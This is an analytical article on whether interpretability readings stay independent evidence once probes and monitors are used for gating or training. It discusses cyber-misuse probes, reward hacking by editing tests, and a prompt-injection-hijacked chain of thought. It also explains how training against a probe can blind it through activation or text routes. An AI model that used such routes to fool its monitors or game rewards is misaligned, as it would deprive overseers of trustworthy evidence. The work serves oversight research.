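# Independent evidence when an explanation method is part of the model it explains

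## Explanation methods and where they sit

An explanation method is a procedure for finding out why a neural network produced a particular output, or what information the network held while producing it. People need such methods because nobody writes a network's rules by hand, so there is no program text to consult when a decision looks odd. Most of these methods began as tools that researchers applied to a finished network. Companies now also use some of them to decide whether an answer reaches the user, and researchers have started to train networks on their results. A method used in these ways can shape the thing it measures, which changes how strong its results are as evidence.

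### How a network predicts and how it learns

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons. The connections between neurons have different strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers pick out edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the neurons produce during it are called activations. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

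Training sets the weights. The developers show the network an example, measure the error in its output, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce that error, make the changes, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning does not require a correct answer for comparison. Outputs receive a score, called the reward, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle of scoring and adjusting is the training loop. Any change to the weights that improves the score satisfies this process, whether or not the developers intended it.

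### What the methods report

A reading is the output of an explanation method on a given case. Depending on the method, it might be a picture, a single number, or a paragraph of English.

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as dividing the credit for one prediction among the features of the input. In the simplest version, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, shows such a map for a photograph of a dog, as a second picture of the same size in which the intensity of each point represents that pixel's influence. If the intense points cluster on the animal, most people will conclude that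 the network relied on the dog and ignored the background. Other versions compare the photograph with a reference, such as an all-black image, and divide the difference between the two scores among the pixels. The choice of reference affects the map, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Many networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each position in the input contributes to a weighted sum. Chaszczewicz gives the example of a network that is given "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and asked "Where is Sandra?" The largest weight falls on the word "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. That word may not have produced the answer, because networks use attention in several layers, and later layers weight the outputs of earlier ones, which are no longer simply the original words.

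A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one concept from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe shows whether information about the concept is present in that part of the network, but not whether the network uses it.

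*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that is the running example here. Reflection AI built it to detect when someone is using its language model, Beam, for a cyberattack. After each token, the probe turns Beam's activations into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means likely harm. In one of the paper's illustrations, which covers 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request, the score starts near zero, climbs, and triggers an alert at the first token where it passes a fixed threshold.

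This probe is a monitor, meaning a detector that flags unwanted behaviour. The other common type is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. Alfano and colleagues had text monitors score the harmfulness of each passage from 0 to 100. In one of their test conversations, a user tells an assistant to overwrite a billing ledger with random bytes, presenting this as a routine step in closing an account. The probe flagged the request, but a text monitor built on Kimi K3 did not. When two monitors disagree like this, someone has to decide which to believe.

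A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) quote one that includes the line, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A reader can tell from this line that a web page has hijacked the model, which a record of the bank transfer alone would not reveal. The text is also part of the model's computation. In the usual language model design, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written tokens, because later layers have no other way to send results back to earlier ones. Korbak and colleagues therefore call the chain of thought a form of working memory, but an incomplete one, since other relevant reasoning may never be written down.

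### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are two different qualities that make an explanation good. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the network relied on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the network, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because the legal decision now rests on reasoning that never took place.

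An explanation method that produces plausible explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness is easy to build. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and attached to a classifier will produce similar sentences, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to the classifier's calculations.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, but none of the highlights shows what the network relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the network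 reached its answer would not need the explanation.

Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that each of these tests rests on its own assumptions, so conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular network and particular inputs.

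### Three positions

An explanation can occupy three positions in relation to the network it explains. Its position depends on whether anything flows back from the method into the network, not on where the method takes its measurements. A probe, for example, reads numbers from the middle of a network but may still count as outside it.

An explanation **outside the network** is post hoc, meaning that someone computes it after the fact and it affects neither the prediction nor the training. The dog's saliency map is post hoc. So were the original probes, because Alain and Bengio blocked the path by which a probe's errors could have altered the network's weights, and they insisted that taking measurements must never influence the network.

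Some explanations are **inside the forward pass**, so the prediction depends on them. Attention weights are an example, because different weights would give a different sum. A chain of thought also qualifies to the extent that the answer builds on it. Some designers force a network to decide through a readable intermediate step, hoping that the explanation will then have to be true. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. The attention weight on "garden" enters the calculation, but that doesn't show that the network answered "garden" for the reason a person would give.

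An explanation method is inside the training loop when the model's weights change in response to the explanation. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several ways to do this with a probe. Developers can add the probe's score to the training loss and backpropagate through the probe, which shows directly which changes to the activations would lower the score. They can add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, where only the resulting number affects the weights. They can also retrain the probe at intervals as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) covers both fixed probes and probes that researchers update during training.

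An explanation can also become part of the training loop unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues give several examples for chains of thought. The same weights may produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Human raters who can see the reasoning may partly base their score for the answer on it. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix faults in their training tasks, over many training runs they may end up favouring models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

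### One probe in each position

The cyber-misuse probe can be in any of the three positions. Suppose its score never reaches the alert threshold in any of them. An observer would like to conclude that nothing harmful happened.

At first the probe only keeps a record. Alfano and colleagues trained it by running recorded conversations through a frozen copy of Beam, one with fixed weights, and fitting the probe to the activations. If the probe then flags nothing, that is ordinary evidence that there was no attack, as good as the probe is accurate. Its makers can estimate how often it misses an attack by testing it on labelled conversations kept out of its training. The estimate carries over to new conversations as long as they resemble the old ones, but they may not. Much of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is about the trouble that probes fitted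 on short prompts have with long ones. Such mistakes are still accidental, because nothing has adjusted Beam to stop the probe from flagging attacks.

Next, the operator connects the probe to a gate. In the set-up that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above the threshold triggers a safety measure in place of the normal continuation of the answer. Their findings informed the probes that Google has put into use in its Gemini models. Alfano and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement, which holds back each piece of generated text until its score has arrived. The gate doesn't change the network's own activations, but the answer the user receives now depends on the probe. If every alert blocks an answer, then every delivered answer has a score below the threshold, including the harmful ones. An auditor who finds low scores on a thousand delivered answers has confirmed that the gate blocks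 high-scoring answers, but has learned nothing about how many attacks got through.

People also adapt to gates. A user whose request fails can reword it until one version goes through, and the versions that go through are the ones the probe misjudges. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks recorded against Beam before the probe was in place. They note that the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay measured how many old attacks the probe would catch, not how attackers would adapt to it.

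In the third position, a high probe score lowers the reward. Alfano and colleagues have not done this, though they mention probe scores as a possible training signal and name robustness under such use as an open question. If someone did, Beam would write several answers to a request for help with an attack, and training would make answers like the low-scoring ones more common. An answer can score low because it is a refusal or harmless help, or because it helps with the attack but happens to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless. The reward does not distinguish between these, so training may increase either. After enough training, the probe would stop giving high scores in either case. The miss rate that its makers measured beforehand would no longer apply, because they measured it on a network that had not been trained to lower the score.

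### When a reading is evidence

When is a good reading evidence about the network, and when is it only evidence that the network was fitted to the method? *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) approaches this question through the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Its builder, Wolfgang von Kempelen, would open the cabinet to show the audience the gears while the player shifted out of sight. The gears were there, but the inspection proved nothing because he had designed the cabinet to pass it.

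Šekrst and Geld focus on whether the check on an explanation stays independent of the explanation, and they contrast two kinds of check. In the first, researchers hypothesize that a language model goes through an internal step representing Texas when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They suppress that step, substitute one for California, and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. If they have misread the step, the answer can easily fail to change as they expect, which refutes the explanation. The second check is used in natural language autoencoders, where one network describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The two networks train together, and a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A description can pass that test by carrying enough information to identify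 the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

Likewise, a low probe score is informative to the extent that a harmful Beam would have scored high, and training against the probe can remove that connection. But the training may also have worked as intended, so that Beam no longer helps with attacks and the low score is correct. To tell which happened, we need a second source of evidence whose mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, which is roughly what independence means in probability theory.

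## What probability and mathematics say about independence

A probe and a text monitor that both work will usually agree, because they respond to the same events. An alert from one makes an alert from the other more likely. Independent evidence therefore can't mean readings that are unrelated overall. It means readings that are unrelated once the truth is fixed. Let H be the hypothesis that a conversation is an attack, and let E1 and E2 be the two readings. They are independent evidence about H if

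P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

and if the same equation holds when H is false. In words, among real attacks, knowing whether the probe fired tells you nothing about whether the text monitor fired, and likewise among harmless conversations.

A reading's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is if H is true than if H is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by this ratio. When two readings are independent, their ratios multiply, so two alerts with a ratio of 9 each have a joint ratio of 81. If the second alert is a copy of the first, the joint ratio stays at 9, and treating the pair as independent overstates the evidence ninefold. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, but *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson, 2001) argues that natural requirements on independent evidence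 rule out all but a very small class of the proposed measures.

### Two instruments or one used twice

Two reports from the same instrument can sometimes count for more than two from separate instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found this counterintuitive result in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and nobody knows which. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, gives a positive report 20% of the time. In the simplified version of the model from Claveau's (2013) *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, two positive reports have a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 if they come from separate instruments and about 7.3 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is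 evidence that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau objects that real instruments seldom fail at random. If an economist computes a misleading correlation twice from the same data, the second result will match the first. A probe likewise produces identical scores from identical activations. Claveau shows that when unreliable instruments have a systematic bias, two fully independent instruments again provide stronger support than one instrument used twice. But most real cases fall between these extremes, where he finds that more independence doesn't always mean stronger support.

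His example of an in-between case is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. A second group, ICARUS, used its own detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN. Its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the explanation, but a fault in the beam could have misled both groups. Similarly, if two probes are fitted to the same labelled conversations, a mistake in the labels would affect both.

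*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both of these models an unreliable instrument delivers totally irrelevant information. Monitors, however, tend to be unreliable only on some kinds of input. A probe that misses one type of attack can still be very good at detecting the others, so the value of a second monitor depends on whether it misses the same type.

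### How often two monitors miss the same attack

Suppose that two monitors each miss a proportion p of attacks. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two records. The covariance of the records is the chance that both monitors miss, minus p². It also equals ρ times the variance of one record, which is p(1 − p). Therefore

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

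If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first monitor misses 100. The second catches 90 of those if it is independent of the first, 45 if ρ = 0.5, and none if ρ = 1.

Negatively correlated misses would be better than independent ones. With these miss rates, ρ can fall as low as −1/9, at which point no attack gets past both monitors. An operator who only wants to catch attacks should look for a second monitor that works well where the first one fails.

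The formula takes ρ as given. Estimating it requires a fairly large set of attacks identified without relying on either monitor. In 100 attacks, we would expect one joint miss if ρ = 0 and five or six if ρ = 0.5, so the two are easy to confuse in a small test.

### What training does to a silent probe

Reward hacking means getting a high training score without doing the intended task, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Suppose a probe for reward hacking gives no flag on 95% of honest runs and 10% of hacking runs. The absence of a flag is then 9.5 times as likely on an honest run as on a hacking run. Developers then train the model to avoid being flagged, and afterwards the probe gives no flag on 80% of hacking runs and still 95% of honest runs. The absence of a flag is now only about 1.2 times as likely on an honest run, so it is almost no evidence of honesty,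 even though the probe hasn't changed.

The developers can't see this directly. They see only how often the probe raises an alarm, and the same alarm rate could have more than one explanation. The table assumes throughout that the probe stays silent on 95% of honest runs.

| Situation | Runs that hack | Hacking runs where the probe is silent | Runs with an alarm | Silent runs that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
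| Before training | 20% | 10% | 22% | 97.4% |
| Training only blinds the probe | 20% | 80% | 8% | 82.6% |
| Training only reduces hacking | 3.5% | 10% | 8% | 99.6% |
| Training does both | 2% | 80% | 5.3% | 98.3% |

The alarm rate falls from 22% to 8% whether the model still hacks in 20% of runs or in only about 3%.

In the last row, a silent run is more likely to be honest than it was before training, even though the probe has become much worse. The essay *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* explains more generally that training can change both a test's likelihood ratio and the base rate, meaning how common the problem is before anyone looks at the test. A large enough improvement in the base rate makes up for a weaker test. That's a good argument that training on a monitor can sometimes produce a better model, but the monitor remains weak evidence. In the last row, someone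 who ignored the probe would already be 98% confident that a run was honest, and that confidence has to rest on other evidence. The probe's silence adds 0.3 percentage points.

Developers could instead use the test only to reject models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the developers try ideas at random and discard every model that fails, they can expect nine aligned and nine misaligned models to pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The essay assumes that a small change in weights would let any failing misaligned model pass. If the developers penalise failure during training, training will probably make that small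 change, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The essay acknowledges that this last figure is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

A reader of the essay objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If the problem is hard, nearly all the ideas may be bad, and discarding models would mostly be an expensive way to find that out. The response essay adds that each failed model should make the developers less confident in their remaining ideas.

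### Double dipping and reused test sets

In practice, unlike in the thought experiment, developers use the rejected models' scores to decide what to try next, so the test influences later models.

Statisticians have studied this problem with test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and set half aside as a holdout set for checking results. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that happened to correlate with the label, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier then scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had not trained on that set in the usual sense, but had used it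 to choose the numbers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes the same effect in competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants submit repeatedly against one hidden test set and their scores often prove inflated when the organisers switch to an unused one.

Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the analyst learns from the holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such disagreements. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

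Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for a closely related mistake, which is using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They first used all of the scans to select small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently between conditions. Then they divided the scans into a training half and a test half, and predicted from the brain activity what each person was seeing and which judgement they were making, with accuracy above 90% for both. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Dividing the scans didn't prevent the mistake, because the test half had already been used to select the tissue.

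When Kriegeskorte and colleagues made the selection with separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the judgement, but only to about 75%, still better than chance, for the type of object. The flawed analysis had therefore made a real finding and a false one look equally good. The researchers found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they didn't think that all of those papers were wrong in their main claims. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a broader kind of circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

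Training against a probe resembles double dipping but is harder to fix. In the two demonstrations, the analyst had fitted the chance quirks of one set of data, and testing on fresh data revealed the error. A network trained against a probe can fit the quirks of the probe itself. If it does, scoring a thousand new conversations with the same probe will only repeat the error, so the developers need a new instrument as well as new data.

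### The same outputs with different explanations

Checking that the network's answers are still correct would show the developers that it performs the task, but it wouldn't avoid the problem, because many different functions can produce the same answers. Suppose an image network has two inputs. The first, x1, is 1 if the picture contains a cow and 0 if it doesn't. The second, x2, is 1 if it contains grass and 0 if it doesn't. Every available picture contains either both or neither, so x1 = x2.

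One network computes f = x1 and another computes f = x2, and they agree on every picture. The gradient is the simplest attribution map, the kind described earlier for the dog photograph. For the first network it is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the cow, and for the second it is (0, 1), which gives it all to the grass. For any number c, the function cx1 + (1 − c)x2 also gives the same answers, and its map is (c, 1 − c). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this underspecification and treats it as one of several statistical failures that affect explanation methods.

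Ordinary training doesn't favour any of these functions, since they all have the same error. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, see this as an opportunity for developers to add a requirement about what the network should rely on. If developers want the network to ignore the grass, they might penalise any gradient on it. This rules out f = x2 and allows f = x1, without reducing accuracy.

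Unfortunately, the penalty also allows

f = 3x2² − 2x2³.

This function is 0 when x2 is 0 and 1 when x2 is 1, so it gets every picture in the data right. Its gradient with respect to x2 is 6x2 − 6x2², which is zero at both values. The map is therefore (0, 0) for every picture, even though the function uses only the grass. Without the penalty, training doesn't favour this curve over the straight line f = x2. With the penalty, the curve scores better, so a zero for the grass in the map no longer distinguishes a network that ignores the grass from one that uses it but is flat at the measured points. A picture of an empty field would distinguish them, since f = x1 gives 0 and the curve gives 1, but the data contain no such picture, so someone would have to make one.

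### Two routes from a probe to the weights

How a probe's score enters training affects what the network is likely to learn from it. Let θ stand for a language model's weights, π(y) for the probability that the model writes the text y, and s(y) for the probe's score when the model processes that text. Both π and s depend on θ. The average score, which the developers want to reduce, is a sum over all possible texts:

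J = Σ π(y) s(y).

The product rule from calculus gives the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average score most steeply. Training moves the opposite way:

∇J = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y).

The first sum is the text route, which changes how often the model writes each text. The second is the activation route, which changes the score a given text receives by changing the activations that the probe reads.

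Suppose the model refuses a harmful request half of the time, which scores 0.1, and helps half of the time, which scores 0.9, so the average score is 0.5. The average falls to 0.1 if the model learns always to refuse, which is the text route. It also falls to 0.1 if the model still helps half of the time but its activations shift until the help scores 0.1, which is the activation route.

A training program can't add up all possible texts, so it works from samples. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive the general rule. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient is the average, over texts that the model writes, of

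s(y) ∇log π(y) + ∇s(y).

The text route needs only the value of the score. The program multiplies that value by the gradient of the text's log probability, whether the score came from a probe, a person or a random number generator. The activation route needs the derivative of the score with respect to the activations, so the program has to backpropagate through the probe.

The training method determines whether a probe score acts through the activation route, the text route or both. When the score is part of a loss on texts that someone else wrote, it can act only through the activation route, because the texts are fixed. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the standard kind for language models, a probe score in the reward normally acts only through the text route. Developers can make it act through both by letting gradients flow through the score during reinforcement learning, and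 Fel and colleagues compare runs with and without this.

A linear probe shows why the activation route is the more worrying one. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, so its numbers form a direction v in the space of activations. The quickest way to lower its score is to move the activations directly against v, and this works equally well whether or not the model's behaviour changes. The same move lowers the score of a second probe, with direction w, in proportion to the overlap between v and w. If the two directions are nearly the same, training against one probe makes both miss more, and their misses become more correlated. A probe whose direction is at right angles to v is unaffected, at least for a small step.

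The derivation predicts that a probe will lose more accuracy when gradients pass through it than when it only adjusts a reward. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained largely reliable in their runs when no gradient passed through its score.

Even so, the text route can still make the probe useless as evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 200 of them hacking, the probe was silent on 760 honest runs and 20 hacking runs. Suppose training eliminates every kind of text that sets off the probe and leaves the rest in their old proportions. The model now hacks in about 2.6% of runs, down from 20%, but the probe misses every remaining hack. Because it is silent on every run, its silence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The activations for any given text needn't have changed. If the model discovers new hacks that the probe also misses, training will favour those too,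 and the hacking rate will rise above 2.6%.

The split into two routes also describes only a single small step, and training takes many. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so a step that makes a refusal more likely can shift how the model represents harmful requests, even though no gradient came through the probe. Fel and colleagues stress that cutting off the gradient does not freeze the activations. One solution is to compute the score from a frozen copy of the original model, so a given text always gets the same score. This closes the activation route and leaves only the selection of texts.

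Activations also change for reasons unrelated to any probe. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features across 13 versions of a model saved during reinforcement learning. The changes were gradual and mostly involved about ten features, and the largest shift grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. A probe on a late layer could therefore become less accurate during training that never used it. Researchers would need a comparison run without the probe before attributing the whole decline to training against it.

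We can't calculate the size of any of these effects from the equations. It depends on how strong the penalty is, how long training lasts, and whether the model learns more easily to stop hacking or to hack in a way the probe misses.

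## Comparing trained networks with randomised ones

Kriegeskorte and colleagues exposed double dipping by running their analysis on random numbers in place of brain scans. In a similar test, called a randomised control, researchers replace a trained neural network's weights with random numbers and compare the explanations of the two networks. The randomised network has the same layers and connections but has learned nothing. If an explanation method gives the same reading for both, the reading isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

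### Two tests for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed the best-known controls of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They were worried about maps that behave like edge detectors, which draw a line wherever an image's brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, but its output for a photograph of a bird looks much like a saliency map. People who see the bird's outline highlighted in a saliency map may believe it shows the network's reasons for answering "bird".

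The first test randomises the weights. The researchers compute a map for a trained network, then give the layer nearest the output new random weights and recompute the map. They continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and keep the others trained. For a weighted sum, like the earlier cow-and-grass functions, the gradient map is the list of weights, so new weights should produce a new map.

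In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and train a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain what connects the scan to the real diagnosis.

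Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with three kinds of measure. Rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The third measure counts the directions of the edges in each part of a map, as a "histogram of gradients", and correlates the counts. (These gradients are changes in brightness across the picture and have nothing to do with the network.)

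### Which methods passed

| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score responds to a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
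| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the pixel values, or by their difference from a reference image | Depends on whether the comparison keeps plus and minus signs |

Guided backpropagation had been popular because its maps are sharp. In the first test, the maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In the second test, where the network had been trained on shuffled labels, they changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

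The result for integrated gradients, in the last row of the table, is harder to judge. After several blocks of Inception v3 had new weights, a bird was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation of the absolute values was still high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps look alike largely because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map of any network. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication, integrated gradients responded to randomisation, as did every other method tested that doesn't modify the gradients.

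Even without the multiplication, a network with random weights can highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, which slides over the picture and feeds units that are either on or off. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby units that are on. In an evenly coloured area, all of these units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from its surroundings, whether the filter is trained or random.

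### Objections to the tests

The choice of pictures could make a good method fail this comparison. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps then match even if the method describes both networks correctly. Photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

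In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over the tasks t that a picture x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σ P(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)].

Here S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random one. The original test used only the ordinary task for each dataset.

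They then designed three tasks for which they knew the right map. In the first, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, the pictures contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In the third, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in all three. In the third task, it highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network and both photographs when applied to the random one.

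This evidence consists mainly of example maps, but a few are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network learned. The original failure still matters for anyone using the method on ordinary digits, because those maps can't show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass the test when the tasks are well designed, passing may be too easy to help choose between them.

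The network's design also matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to three detectors, networks that find and label objects in a scene. They scored each combination by eye on 15 images, and the scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods did well on EfficientDet-D0. This detector has none of the units at which guided backpropagation removes negative gradients, so guided backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that was unrelated to the objects but raised the structural similarity between maps.

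Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two broader objections. They started from the finding that guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but beat the gradient when they blurred the areas each map marked as important and measured the drop in the network's score.

One objection to the test is that random noise can pass it because of how similarity is measured. Structural similarity includes a factor that depends on the covariance between matching patches of the two maps. This covariance is near zero for two maps of random noise, so their similarity is too. A method that ignored the network and drew a new random picture every time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep networks are known to look rather like noise, which may explain some of the gradient's success in the test.

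The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if a layer has two groups of activations of equal size, one at least ten times as strong as the other, random weights give the weak group a larger positive effect on the next unit than the strong group at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

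Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when new weights change the network's behaviour. They recommend using the test as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They also suggest comparing only the parts of the picture that the unrandomised layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both repairs are hard to define for networks in general, so the test would lose the simplicity that made it popular.

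That advice applies to methods promoted for how much their maps change when the network is randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents maps that go almost blank when only the output layer is randomised. The layers below still respond to the bird exactly as before, so the size of the change doesn't make the map more faithful. Passing the checks is also weaker evidence when a method was designed to pass them.

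Recent work still includes the yes-or-no use. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a way to read concepts from a model's neurons and requires two null tests before anyone relies on a reading. These establish that the reading differs from what the arithmetic or the choice of examples alone would produce. Seven further checks, such as those on the number and length of the prompts, limit what the reading can support but can't invalidate it. Each new model has to go through all nine again, and by that rule so would a model that developers have just trained against one of its own readings.

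### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to split them into simpler parts. It has a very wide middle layer and is trained to reconstruct the original activations with only a few units in that layer active at a time. Each of these units is called a latent and is a candidate feature of the larger network. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. They then test whether a model given only the description can predict which words activate the latent.

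Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this whole procedure on random networks. They used the Pythia language models, which are transformers (the usual design for a language model) with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the original and on several random versions. One version had entirely random weights, and another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. They also ran the trained model on noise by giving every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

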